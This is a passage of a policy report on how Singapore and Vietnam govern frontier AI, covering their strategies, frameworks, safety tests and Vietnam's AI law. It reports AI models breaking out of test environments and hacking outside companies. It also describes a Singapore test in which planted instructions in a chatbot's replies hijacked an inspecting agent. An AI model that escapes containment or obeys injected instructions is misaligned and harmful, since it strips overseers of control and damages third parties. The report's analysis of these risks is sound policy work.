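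The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Neither loss of control nor large-scale misuse would necessarily cause extinction. An official can reject Coxon's timetable and still worry about a model that breaks into a port's computers.

### Shared tools and shared defences

The present harms are certain, but the remedies may not work. UNODC found that international crackdowns have moved the scam industry around without shrinking it. According to SC Media, it blamed corruption and collusion between officials and criminal groups, whose profits make up a significant part of GDP in some countries. If corrupt officials are the obstacle, moving an AI specialist from frontier testing to anti-fraud work may achieve very little, and the 1% saving in the arithmetic above could be optimistic.

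Models built by companies elsewhere can still reach Southeast Asia. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. The July 2026 break-ins also began with tests inside AI companies and spread to the systems of outsiders who had no part in the tests, and those outsiders could have included a bank in Bangkok.

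Such a bank might also be easier to hack. In an interview republished by the industry association BIIA, AI policy researcher Jam Kraprayoon says that ASEAN countries may be more exposed to AI-driven cyberattacks because many of them start from a lower standard of basic security. This weakens the case for ignoring large-scale misuse in particular. Vietnam's government can influence how well the country's power stations are prepared for an attack, even if it has no say in how a company in California trains its models.

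Fraud and serious cyberattacks also draw on some of the same abilities. A system that can research a victim, write a convincing message and carry out several steps without help can be used to empty a pensioner's account or to get an engineer's password at an electricity company. In February 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon called AI agents mediocre at this, citing a trial in which agents completed a scam only 36% of the time, and said that people ran most malicious operations, with AI as an aid. Since then, models have broken into real companies on their own, so both remarks are out of date.

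Ee and Kraprayoon also worried that cheaper attack tools would let less skilled groups, including terrorists, attack critical infrastructure. Scam syndicates already have money, staff and ways to launder the proceeds. They could easily be among the first to buy better tools, and a police force that treats them purely as a consumer-protection problem may not notice when they do.

Some safeguards therefore help against both kinds of harm. If developers test a model's refusals in Thai or Khmer, local users get a safer product and criminals in any country lose a way around its safeguards. Developers in Thailand have already built Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for AI-generated Thai text. According to BIIA, the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes are working on AgentID, a tool for identifying and managing AI agents. It might help banks spot automated scammers and help investigators find out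 whose agent had entered a system without permission.

Measures against present harms only partly overlap with measures against risks from advanced AI. Retraining call-centre workers and running a hotline that freezes stolen bank transfers are both worthwhile, but neither would help anyone notice or stop a model that had escaped its developer's control.

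## Singapore: voluntary frameworks and safety testing

Singapore's government has paid attention to advanced AI, which complicates the criticism that the region's governments overlook it. Its 2023 strategy mentions loss of control, although the country profile by Chua and colleagues omits this. Since then, Singaporean officials have written about dangerous capabilities, hosted two international meetings on AI safety and tested AI agents themselves. Almost none of this work has imposed requirements on companies.

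### Loss of control in the national strategy

The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) sets out 15 actions for the following three to five years, most of them about industry, skills, computing power and data. It mentions loss of control once, in the chapter on a "trusted environment", where the government describes risks ranging from poor model quality to "fears around the loss of control and existential risks". The government says it is open to all perspectives on these risks and will start with two goals: making AI systems reliable and reflective of suitable human values, and preventing people from using them for harm.

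The strategy therefore mentions the risk but assigns no one a task specific to it. Action 13 comes closest. It commits the government to research with partners on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). It also commits the government to risk-based rules, but the example contrasts AI in video games with AI that helps managers choose job candidates. Such rules classify AI by its use, so they have no obvious place for a general-purpose model that is dangerous however customers use it.

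Singapore's strategy gives more attention to misuse. The government warns that AI could increase the scale, speed and sophistication of scams, cyberattacks and disinformation, and under Action 14 it promises security guidelines for organisations that run AI systems. The strategy does not mention biological weapons or treat the most capable models as a separate category.

On 20 May 2026 the Government of Singapore published an update to the strategy that no longer mentions loss of control. The update now uses "frontier" to describe companies and innovation that Singapore hopes to attract. On safety, it covers testing tools, guidance for particular sectors, scams and public confidence. Its closest reference to loss of control is a remark that autonomous systems in high-stakes fields need tailored safeguards.

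This is only limited evidence of the government's views, because the update came out two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, and Singapore was hosting a meeting of safety scientists that same month. By September, Prime Minister Wong was writing that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). The government was clearly considering the risks from advanced AI, but treated them as a matter more for scientists and diplomats than for its domestic ministries.

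According to the update, Singapore also does more than import AI. Yi Tay, a Singaporean researcher, leads a Google DeepMind team there that works on Gemini, Google's flagship model. Google surely makes its main decisions elsewhere, but some of the work on a frontier model happens in Singapore, where a Singaporean law could apply to it.

### Thresholds for dangerous models

Singapore addresses dangerous models most directly in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore launched in 2023 to develop AI testing tools, produced the framework with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's digital regulator. The framework says governments will need more transparency about "advanced models that have national security or societal implications". It adds that policymakers could set risk thresholds and apply extra oversight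 to models above them.

A later chapter, on research, warns that people's ability to align and control AI must keep pace with "future catastrophic risks". It recommends testing trained models for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication (copying themselves without human help) and planning over long periods. A model with both abilities would be much harder to stop, so the framework covers loss of control, although it doesn't use that phrase.

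The AI Verify Foundation asks developers to disclose the data they used, the model's test results and its known risks in a format similar to a food label. It also asks them to give outsiders a way to report safety flaws. After a serious incident, a company might have to notify the public and the government, but the Foundation does not specify which incidents are severe enough to require this.

The tests the framework recommends also don't match the dangers it describes. The starting set of evaluations covers robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance. A model could do well on all five and still be able to copy itself or hack into a bank. The framework acknowledges a lack of tests for dangerous capabilities, which was a reasonable explanation in June 2024 but is less so now that Britain's AI Security Institute can test models on a simulated company network.

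Singapore seems to have published no thresholds for applying extra safeguards to AI models. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, was still describing them as something for countries to agree on. Tan wanted credible tests of whether models can assist advanced cyber operations or biological research, or take actions on their own, and extra safeguards for models that crossed an important threshold. His proposal was more specific than anything in the national strategy, but the framework had suggested the same idea 27 months earlier.

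### Advice for organisations that deploy agents

Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of digital policy, launched a separate framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by her ministry, MDDI. A revised version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May. It advises organisations that deploy agents, typically banks or hospitals, whether they build or buy them. Companies like OpenAI appear mainly as suppliers, with whom the deploying organisation should settle responsibilities by contract.

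IMDA lists five types of risk, including "unauthorised actions", which an agent takes outside its permitted authority. It adds that agents may act too fast for anyone to catch these actions before they cause harm. The May revision added coverage of risks from groups of agents, including collusion that nobody instructed and behaviour that testing each agent alone would not predict. These risks closely resemble loss of control, though IMDA doesn't use that term or "frontier model".

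IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to block forbidden actions technically instead of relying on written instructions, which an agent may ignore. A person should approve anything irreversible. IMDA also recommends checking whether reviewers are rubber-stamping requests, which may be the case if they almost never reject one or decide in seconds. For a "catastrophic agentic malfunction", the organisation should consider shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. This shutdown advice partly fills the gap that Roupakia and colleagues found in the region's procedures for withdrawing harmful systems.

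In one of IMDA's case studies of such advice in practice, Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with an audit every two weeks. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

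When GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave its staff coding agents in October 2025, it kept the agents off critical systems and barred connections to outside tools. As it widens access, it lets users choose sealed-off environments where agents can run some commands without asking each time, because constant approval requests tire people out. This compromise is sensible, but it means less human checking as use grows.

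The framework would probably not have prevented the break-ins of July 2026. IMDA recommends running agents in self-contained environments for high-risk tasks, but Lee notes that OpenAI's agent was in a controlled testing environment when it broke out. IMDA gives no method for checking whether an environment can contain a frontier model. That would be a lot to expect from a guide for banks and hospitals, but Singapore has no equivalent guide for developers' own tests.

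Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company whose agent wrecks a customer's database can face a claim under ordinary law, but it has no duty to take the precautions that IMDA recommends.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known work on advanced AI is a pair of documents about research. One is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting Singapore held on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 people from 11 countries. It builds on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and went through several rounds of comments and revision. It divides the field into assessing risks,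 building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use.

A second meeting followed in May 2026, with people from 12 countries. Its supporters included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has contributors from the British, Korean and Japanese safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's IT ministry and the Shanghai AI Lab, among others. AI Safety Asia, which helped to produce the "blind spot" study, also took part.

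Singapore got American and Chinese researchers to put their names to the same text on this subject, an achievement in science diplomacy that few governments could match. The documents recommend research priorities to researchers and funders. They do not bind the governments whose officials contribute, and developers can ignore every recommendation without breaking a rule. Drafters who look for broad agreement will also tend to avoid the questions that divide governments most, such as when a company should have to stop training a model.

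The table sets out how Singapore's texts treat the three subjects and who is supposed to act.

| Text | Frontier models | Loss of control | Dangerous misuse | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy 2.0, December 2023 | No separate category | Named once, as a fear | Scams, cyberattacks, disinformation | Government agencies |
| Generative AI framework, June 2024 | "Advanced models" that may need extra oversight | Autonomous replication; people's ability to control AI | Disinformation; lack of tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, deployers, policymakers and researchers, voluntarily |
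| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | A subject of research | A subject of research | A subject of research | Researchers and funders |
| Agentic AI framework, January 2026, revised May | Not named | Unauthorised actions; "catastrophic" malfunction | Attackers who hijack agents | Organisations that deploy agents, voluntarily |
| Strategy update, May 2026 | "Frontier" firms to attract | Not named | Scams, cyberattacks, misinformation | Government agencies |

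### The safety institute and the tests

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the centre opened in June 2022 with an initial S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. Its task was to lead research on trustworthy AI and other "trust technologies". The funding predates ChatGPT, and the centre also supports research on sharing data without exposing personal information, so the S$50 million is not a budget for testing frontier models.

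The institute's mandate is research. None of Singapore's frameworks gives it the right to demand a model from a developer, see unpublished test results or delay a release. It works with its counterparts abroad, for example by testing models with Japan. Such cooperation suits a small country because each partner can contribute languages and specialists that the others lack. Singapore's 2026 update mentions this cooperation only in passing and gives no results.

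The most informative test in these documents was of computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. GovTech, IMDA and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency ran it with Google. They asked the agents to check government websites for faults, test the safety of other companies' chatbots, and help citizens apply for social assistance.

For the chatbot work, the testers collected real prompts of varying length, language and format that people had used to get round chatbots' safeguards. IMDA reports that the agent handled the different languages and formats well but often failed to copy long answers accurately, because it was reading them from screenshots. On the social assistance forms, it included personal details that the application did not need in "a significant number of cases". Its recorded reasoning sometimes assumed that it had to pass on all the information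 it had.

The testers also simulated a malicious chatbot by planting instructions in its replies that told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. In some runs the agent followed them, which means a hostile system could take over the tool meant to inspect it. The testers suggested restricting the agent to a list of approved sites. IMDA's summary gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how common these faults are.

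Private testers do similar work through the AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where companies let independent firms test their AI products. It had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. In one case, the property developer City Developments wanted to know whether its internal AI system would leak data between departments. The testers logged in as staff with limited access and asked indirect questions. For example, they used an account meant for the property division to ask about a hotel's revenue.

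These are useful tests of products in the settings where people will use them. They don't measure what an attacker could do with a frontier model, or whether the model would try to escape its developer's control.

### The partnership with Microsoft

CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (12 June 2026) reported that IMDA and Microsoft were working together on AI safety. Both said the partnership was crucial because AI was moving faster than any single organisation could manage.

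The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A regulator that wants to understand frontier models needs help from companies that have access to them, and Microsoft knows things that IMDA could not easily find out itself. But Microsoft is on track to invest S$7 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure in Singapore by 2029, and it commented on both frameworks. IMDA calls itself an economic developer as well as a regulator, so it has reasons to keep Microsoft happy. This conflict of interest is worth watching, though there is no evidence that it has changed any safety decision.

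In any case, a partnership can bind only the parties to it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is one of them.

### Whether any binding duty exists

As of early December 2026, Singapore appears to have no law that puts safety duties specifically on frontier developers, and no published bill to create one. In its May update, the Government of Singapore was still "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation" (a single AI law for all sectors) and promised that any approach would stay "practical and calibrated". The update also announces a Digital Infrastructure Act, which it presents as a way to raise the environmental standards of data centres. The financial regulator has consulted on AI guidelines for banks, and the health authorities revised theirs for healthcare in 2026. Both sets are for organisations that use AI.

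The government has chosen to start with voluntary rules. It argued in its 2023 strategy that nobody can foresee all the risks that might emerge, so regulators should stay agile and learn by experiment. The 2026 update adds that officials have found it useful to test their assumptions through voluntary frameworks first, and that they will legislate "where necessary and effective". IMDA's guide to agents shows an advantage of this approach. IMDA revised it within four months, using comments from more than 60 companies, which is faster than parliaments usually amend laws.

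Another reason is that risks differ by sector, and a financial regulator understands banks better than a central AI office would. Singapore also has an economic motive. The strategy describes the country's regulation as "pro-innovation" and lists regulatory frameworks among the tools for attracting AI companies.

Critics such as Htoo object that non-binding rules change little. In Singapore, this objection is strongest against the claim that voluntary frameworks test the government's assumptions. The companies in the sandbox volunteered. A developer with something to hide has no reason to join them, and officials will not learn what it withholds. Wong said in October that governments depend on developers for what they know about frontier models' safety. Voluntary schemes can therefore show whether willing companies can follow the advice, but they reveal very little about unwilling companies,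 which are the main reason to have a law.

The case for regulating AI sector by sector is also stronger for loan software than for frontier models. Hundreds of banks, clinics and ministries may depend on the same frontier model. A financial regulator can check how a bank uses the model but has no authority over how the developer trained or contained it.

Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to report accidents. The generative AI framework itself describes a possible model, the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days. Singapore could adopt a similar requirement for frontier developers without first deciding which safety tests are best.

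Rules about training might lead a foreign developer to withdraw its product from such a small market, which is a serious concern. The government could raise the same objection to a reporting duty, but that is far easier to obey, and the large developers have a lot to lose by leaving Singapore. Google DeepMind has staff there, and OpenAI helped build the government's public-service chatbot.

### The four questions applied to Singapore

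Singapore's 2023 strategy explicitly names loss of control as a risk, and the frameworks describe autonomous replication and agents that exceed their authority. The texts also name large-scale misuse, mainly for cyberattacks. Tan's speech mentioned biological misuse, which is not in the strategy.

Singapore's safety institute studies trustworthy AI, IMDA writes the guidance, and the Cyber Security Agency is fairly clearly responsible for cyberattacks. None of Singapore's policy texts makes any of the three responsible for loss of control, whereas the mandate of South Korea's safety institute includes it.

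Singapore's AI frameworks are voluntary. Its general laws hold companies liable for damage, but they do not require a frontier developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to report that a model has escaped.

Singapore has testing tools, specialists and experience in examining agents, which is more than most countries have, but it lacks a specific power to make a developer cooperate. If an agent escaped from a test at an AI company's Singapore office, officials could probably interpret the logs. But they would have to ask the company to share them, unless the escape led to a criminal or cybersecurity investigation under older laws.

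## Vietnam: whether a general AI law reaches frontier models

Unlike Singapore, Vietnam has made its AI rules binding. The National Assembly passed its AI law, Law 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025, by 429 votes out of 434 according to People's Army Newspaper (2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026. It has no chapter on frontier models, but that would be a serious omission only if its general rules don't cover them.

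### The argument that general rules are enough

A law that classifies AI systems by the damage they could cause should cover a model that could help a criminal shut down a power station, just as it covers a faulty diagnostic program in a hospital. It should also cover next year's models without an amendment. A separate chapter on frontier models would have to define them, and such definitions soon go out of date.

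Vietnamese officials described the law in terms that support this argument. Hanoi Times reported that Nguyen Manh Hung, the Minister of Science and Technology, wanted a single legal framework for developing AI safely and for people's benefit. Ninh Gia explained in *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government designed the bill as a flexible framework law and left the details to later decrees. Its safeguards for high-risk systems drew on those of the EU and South Korea, and its measures to promote AI resembled Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

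The minister's main principle was that AI is a support tool and humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters, which VietnamPlus calls a "human-in-command" approach. This principle became part of Article 4. LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), says the article requires people to keep the ability to control and intervene in "all decisions and behaviors of AI systems". A model of any size that breaks out of a test and attacks someone else's computers violates that principle, so an official could fairly claim that the law already forbids loss of control.

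But Article 4 is a list of principles. Whether a developer has to do anything about them depends on the articles that follow.

### From risk tiers to duties

Article 9 divides AI systems into three tiers. A high-risk system could significantly damage life, health, people's rights, the public interest or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is low-risk. The criteria include the system's sector of use, number of users and scale of impact.

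The provider (whoever puts the system on the market under its own name) chooses its risk tier. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must prepare a file supporting its choice and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch. The notification is a self-declaration, and the ministry's online portal is supposed to issue an identification code automatically, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Officials can later order a provider to reclassify a system or suspend its use if they find the declaration was wrong or dishonest.

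High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which is a check that they meet the law's requirements. An outside body must certify any system on a special list, while providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own. The requirements include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping technical records and designing the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. None of them specifies a test for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

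The Prime Minister's office decides which systems are on the high-risk list. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed the first version, Decision 33, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026), and it took effect on 15 August 2026. Its 46 systems belong to six sectors: transport, ethnicity and religion, education, healthcare, banking, and judicial proceedings (China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*). The list does not cover energy, telecommunications, cybersecurity or general-purpose AI. Article 9 defines high risk by potential damage, so a provider could in principle classify an unlisted system as high-risk, but few companies will volunteer for the heavier duties that follow.

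Incident reporting is the part of the law most useful against advanced AI, because it applies to every tier. An incident is serious if a running AI system causes or is likely to cause significant damage to people's lives, property, cybersecurity or public order, among other things. Disruption of information systems that matter to national security also counts. Developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also request a suspension or recall.

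The law covers foreign companies that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Those that provide a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in the country, and if the system requires outside certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. These requirements do not apply to foreign providers of medium- or low-risk systems.

Article 7 bans certain acts, including using AI to break the law, exploiting vulnerable people and spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security. It also bans obstructing or disabling the mechanisms people use to supervise and control AI. This last ban applies to organisations and individuals, so an engineer who switches off a monitoring system may violate it. It does not extend to loss of control in which a model evades monitoring by itself, since the model is not a person and cannot be prosecuted.

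Article 1 of the AI law exempts AI activities that serve only national defence, security or government encryption. Many countries make similar exemptions to protect secrecy. A hacking model built solely for a security agency would therefore need no classification, conformity assessment or incident report under the law, although it could do as much harm if it leaked as a misused commercial model.

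### The frontier provisions that disappeared

The final law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to build. Article 16 lists them as part of national AI infrastructure, and Article 18 gives priority to research on them and on language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. Neither article imposes safety duties on developers of general-purpose models. The law does not use the term "systemic risk", which the EU uses for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

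The 6 October 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội [National Assembly], 2025), had a section of three articles on general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk would have had to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm. They would also have had to track and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

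The Quốc hội draft of 10 October went further by giving the authorities power to order the provider of such a model to reduce a risk by a deadline, pause the model's distribution, or withdraw it from the Vietnamese market. They could use the first two powers whenever they had reasonable grounds to expect serious harm, without waiting for an accident.

| Subject | Draft of 6 October 2025 | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 |
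|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four, including "unacceptable" | Four, including "unacceptable" | Three, plus a list of prohibited acts |
| General-purpose models | Duties for providers | Duties for developers, providers and users | Models the state should build |
| What makes a model a systemic risk | Training compute above a threshold, significant impact in Vietnam, or official designation | High-impact abilities, crossing a technical threshold, or official designation | Not mentioned |
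| Adversarial testing | Required for systemic-risk models | Required for systemic-risk models | Not required |
| Notice before a powerful model's release | Required above the compute threshold | Required for high-impact models and those above the threshold | Only as part of notifying a medium- or high-risk system |
| Activities abroad | Covered if they affect the market or users in Vietnam | Covered if they affect people, organisations or systems in Vietnam | Foreign parties covered for AI activities in Vietnam |

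The October drafts defined systemic risk as a danger specific to a general-purpose model's high-impact abilities that could spread widely or across borders and significantly affect the economy, public security, basic rights or the environment. The definition did not mention models escaping human control, but a tester looking for severe risks would almost certainly have had to consider it. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, noted that the draft's treatment of general-purpose models drew heavily on EU concepts.

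The 10 October draft required developers and providers to act on a system's "unexpected behaviour" as well as on technical faults, and to pause or recall a system that might cause harm. The final law drops the phrase "unexpected behaviour", and the duty now depends on a serious incident, which includes events likely to cause significant damage. A model's escape could still count before anyone was hurt, but the developer would first have to conclude that significant damage was likely.

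The provisions seem to have been dropped in stages. The National Assembly's library record for the autumn session, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025), lists "systemic risk" as one of three keywords for the first two drafts. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reported that a new version had cut the obligations for general-purpose models and dropped data-localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers. That version added fines of up to 2% of a company's global revenue. The bill that the minister presented on 21 November still had four risk tiers, according to VietNamNet. The fourth tier and the revenue-based fines had been removed by the final vote (MLex, *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*, 2025).

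This history bears on the debate over why the region's strategies leave out advanced AI, because a clause dropped between drafts is one of the few signs that an omission was deliberate. Vietnam's drafters knew about the risks of the most powerful models, wrote duties to address them and then removed those duties, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. Other changes made at about the same time suggest that the drafters wanted to reduce the burden on companies, but they don't show that officials thought the risks weren't real. Vietnam also hopes to build its own general-purpose models, which would have had to meet the same requirements.

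The final law is stricter than the two October drafts on internal research and testing. Both drafts exempted these activities, although the later one withdrew the exemption if a test affected outsiders. The law has no such exemption and expressly covers research and development. If a developer tested a model in Hanoi and the model broke into a bank, the developer would have to act and notify the authorities.

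### A foreign model and a cyberattack

Suppose a company in California sells a general-purpose model in Vietnam. Anyone can open an account and use its chat app, and businesses can pay to connect their own software to the model through an interface. A firm in Da Nang uses the interface to build a helpdesk assistant. A criminal in Hanoi uses the chat app to find a weakness in a provincial electricity company's network and write code to attack it.

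The law covers the California company because it supplies an AI system to people in Vietnam. The company is the provider of the chat app. The Da Nang firm is the provider of the helpdesk assistant, which it sells under its own name, and the California company is only the developer of the model inside it.

That distinction removes most of the developer's duties for the helpdesk product. According to Index.vn, the government's implementing decree, Decree 142, requires the classification of AI systems but not of models, unless a model is part of a particular system. The Da Nang firm therefore has to classify its assistant, including the model. But the decree limits the firm's file to information the firm can lawfully obtain and control. The final law also dropped the October drafts' requirement that model providers give technical documents to their business customers, so the firm may know very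 little about what the model can do.

The California company must classify its chat app itself. On a literal reading of Article 9, a model that can break into a power company could significantly damage national security and is therefore high-risk. The British tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a simulated company network in every run would support that reading. But a general chat app is not in any of the six sectors on the Prime Minister's list, and its ordinary danger is that people mistake its output for a human's, so a company could declare it medium-risk in fairly good faith.

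In that case its main duties before launch are to notify the ministry, make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and put machine-readable marks on any audio, images and video the app generates, but these duties would not hinder the criminal.

If the company classified the app as high-risk, it would have to manage the risks, keep records and show that people could intervene. It could carry out the conformity assessment itself unless the app were on the list for outside certification. A conscientious developer would probably test for hacking ability as part of managing risk, but if a less careful one concentrated on wrong answers and bias, an inspector would have difficulty identifying a provision it had broken.

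The criminal's attack breaches Article 7 and older criminal laws. The ban on providing AI *for the purpose of* breaking the law does not apply to the California company, because it sold a general tool. The 6 October draft would have treated the company differently, because its "unacceptable" tier included systems whose design or use assists or facilitates acts that the law forbids. Taken literally, that wording could have outlawed almost every capable model and many less capable ones. The drafters were right to drop it, but they could have kept the adversarial tests.

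The incident rules probably apply once the electricity company's systems fail. Their definition of an incident is broad, and the better reading is that an event in the chat app's operation caused the damage, though the app's maker might argue that nothing went wrong because the app worked as intended. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 gives providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) 72 hours to make a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious incidents. They must also submit a follow-up report within 15 days and preserve the relevant logs.

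Each party may see only part of the event. The electricity company knows that somebody attacked it but not that an AI system helped. The California company has the conversation in its records but may not know that the attack succeeded or where it happened. Nobody will report the case as an AI incident unless the California company's own monitoring catches the criminal or the police find the account.

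If the ministry finds out, it can request the suspension or recall of the chat app. A company without staff or assets in Vietnam might refuse, and a medium-risk provider does not need a contact point there. The electricity company would also struggle to get compensation. Article 29 makes the deployer of a high-risk system pay for damage the system causes, even if the deployer followed the rules, but the app was not high-risk and the criminal's private account has no deployer in the legal sense.

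The law covers even less when a model acts on its own. If a California developer's unreleased model broke into a Vietnamese bank during testing, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the developer would have placed no system on the Vietnamese market, and it would be hard to call the test an AI activity "in Vietnam". Both October drafts had language on effects in Vietnam that might have covered such a case, although their exemptions for testing would have complicated it. Under the final text, the bank would have to rely mainly on cybersecurity and criminal law.

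### Decrees and deadlines

The government or the Prime Minister could bring general-purpose chat apps into the law's top tier without another vote, because the National Assembly left the classification criteria to the government and the high-risk list to the Prime Minister. This flexibility is the best argument for a framework law. But besides changing the list, officials would need to specify tests for dangerous abilities, find people who could judge the results, and persuade foreign developers to cooperate. The last is a problem for any country that imports its AI.

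The 2026 measures have not gone in that direction so far. Decree 142, issued on 30 April and in force a day later, sets out how to classify systems, manage high-risk ones and report incidents. It is also meant to avoid over-classification, so internal tools, office software and some back-end systems may fall outside the two upper tiers. This is reasonable for a program that sorts invoices, but it could be a mistake for an AI agent with access to a company's whole network, which might also count as an internal tool.

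The government also dropped a local operations requirement that would have given it more control over foreign providers. The requirement was in the draft decree released for consultation in February but not in the final version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins add that the decree leaves unclear how the law's own local presence rule applies to cross-border services.

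The online portal for notifications and incident reports had not opened by 5 June 2026, five weeks after the decree took effect, and officials had announced no formal alternative. Companies therefore faced a deadline for reporting emergencies without an official channel for submitting the reports.

Providers and deployers of systems already operating before 1 March 2026 have extra time to comply, until 1 March 2027 or, in healthcare, education and finance, until 1 September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie. These dates imply a much shorter phase-in than the four years mentioned in Fong's Fulcrum article. Officials can still suspend an older system before these deadlines if they decide it could cause serious damage. The high-risk list also came with a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems enters into force*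 (2026).

New systems get no such delay, but the law does not settle whether an old chat app becomes a new system when it gets a new model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight months after the law took effect. If OpenAI put it into an app that Vietnamese customers were already using, the company could argue that the app still had until March 2027 to comply. Decree 142 requires a fresh classification when a change materially alters a system's risks. That would be a good answer to OpenAI's argument, though nobody seems to have tested it.

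Industry has also requested an 18-month moratorium. The request is understandable for ordinary high-risk systems, since companies had one day between the decree's publication and its entry into force, and had no portal once it took effect. The law contains few safeguards for frontier models, so a moratorium would delay few. But if it covered incident reporting, it would suspend the one duty that could bring a dangerous model to the government's attention. Reporting an accident takes far less preparation than a conformity assessment, so the government could delay the assessments while still requiring incident reports.

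### The strategy behind the law

Vietnam's first national AI strategy dates from 2021. On 15 September 2025, the Ministry of Science and Technology announced that an updated version would follow by the end of the year, under the principle of AI for humans that is "safe, autonomous, cooperative, inclusive" and sustainable (Tilleke & Gibbins (2025)). Article 19 of the law now requires the Prime Minister to review the strategy at least every three years, or sooner after major changes in technology or markets. The advances in AI hacking during 2026 seem major enough to require an early review.

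The same article requires indicators for measuring the country's AI development. It lists safety among the strategy's purposes, but it does not require the strategy to cover the assessment of dangerous models or preparation for an AI-related emergency. The Prime Minister could include both without changing the law.

The law gives a fair idea of the government's priorities. Ten of its 35 articles deal with infrastructure, data, skills, markets and support for companies, and seven with classifying and managing risky systems. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reported that the plan for 2026 included a decree on a National AI Development Fund as well as the one on compliance. In October, Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reported that Vietnamese generative AI systems could be tested with legal protection if they met certain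 conditions. Under Article 21, the results of such tests can count towards a conformity assessment or reduce a company's other duties. The scheme could give officials valuable practice in examining models, but it is aimed at domestic developers, whose models are not the most dangerous.

One of the infrastructure rules may still help with safety. The Prime Minister is to issue a list of important AI applications in essential sectors, and these must run on national AI infrastructure so that they remain secure and controllable. If the government enforces this rule, a fault or shutdown at a foreign developer would be less likely to disable all the listed applications at once. The rule would not protect them from an attacker who used a foreign model.

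### How the law answers the four questions

Vietnam's law comes close to naming loss of control as a risk. Article 4 requires human control over all AI behaviour, which is more specific than a promise of "human-centred" AI, but the law never describes a system acting against its operators' wishes as a danger to prepare for. It covers misuse in general terms by banning the use of AI to break the law. The definition of a serious incident includes cybersecurity, but biological weapons are not mentioned.

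The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for AI as a whole, and other ministries for their own sectors. No body is specifically responsible for loss of control or dangerous capabilities. The October drafts would have created a National Committee on AI under the Prime Minister, with the power to designate models as systemic risks, but the final law has no such committee.

Vietnam does better than Singapore on the third question. Developers and providers must by law respond to and report serious incidents, which could include both a large cyberattack and a model escaping from a test in Vietnam. The duty begins when damage has happened or is likely, and nothing expressly requires developers to look for dangerous abilities before release.

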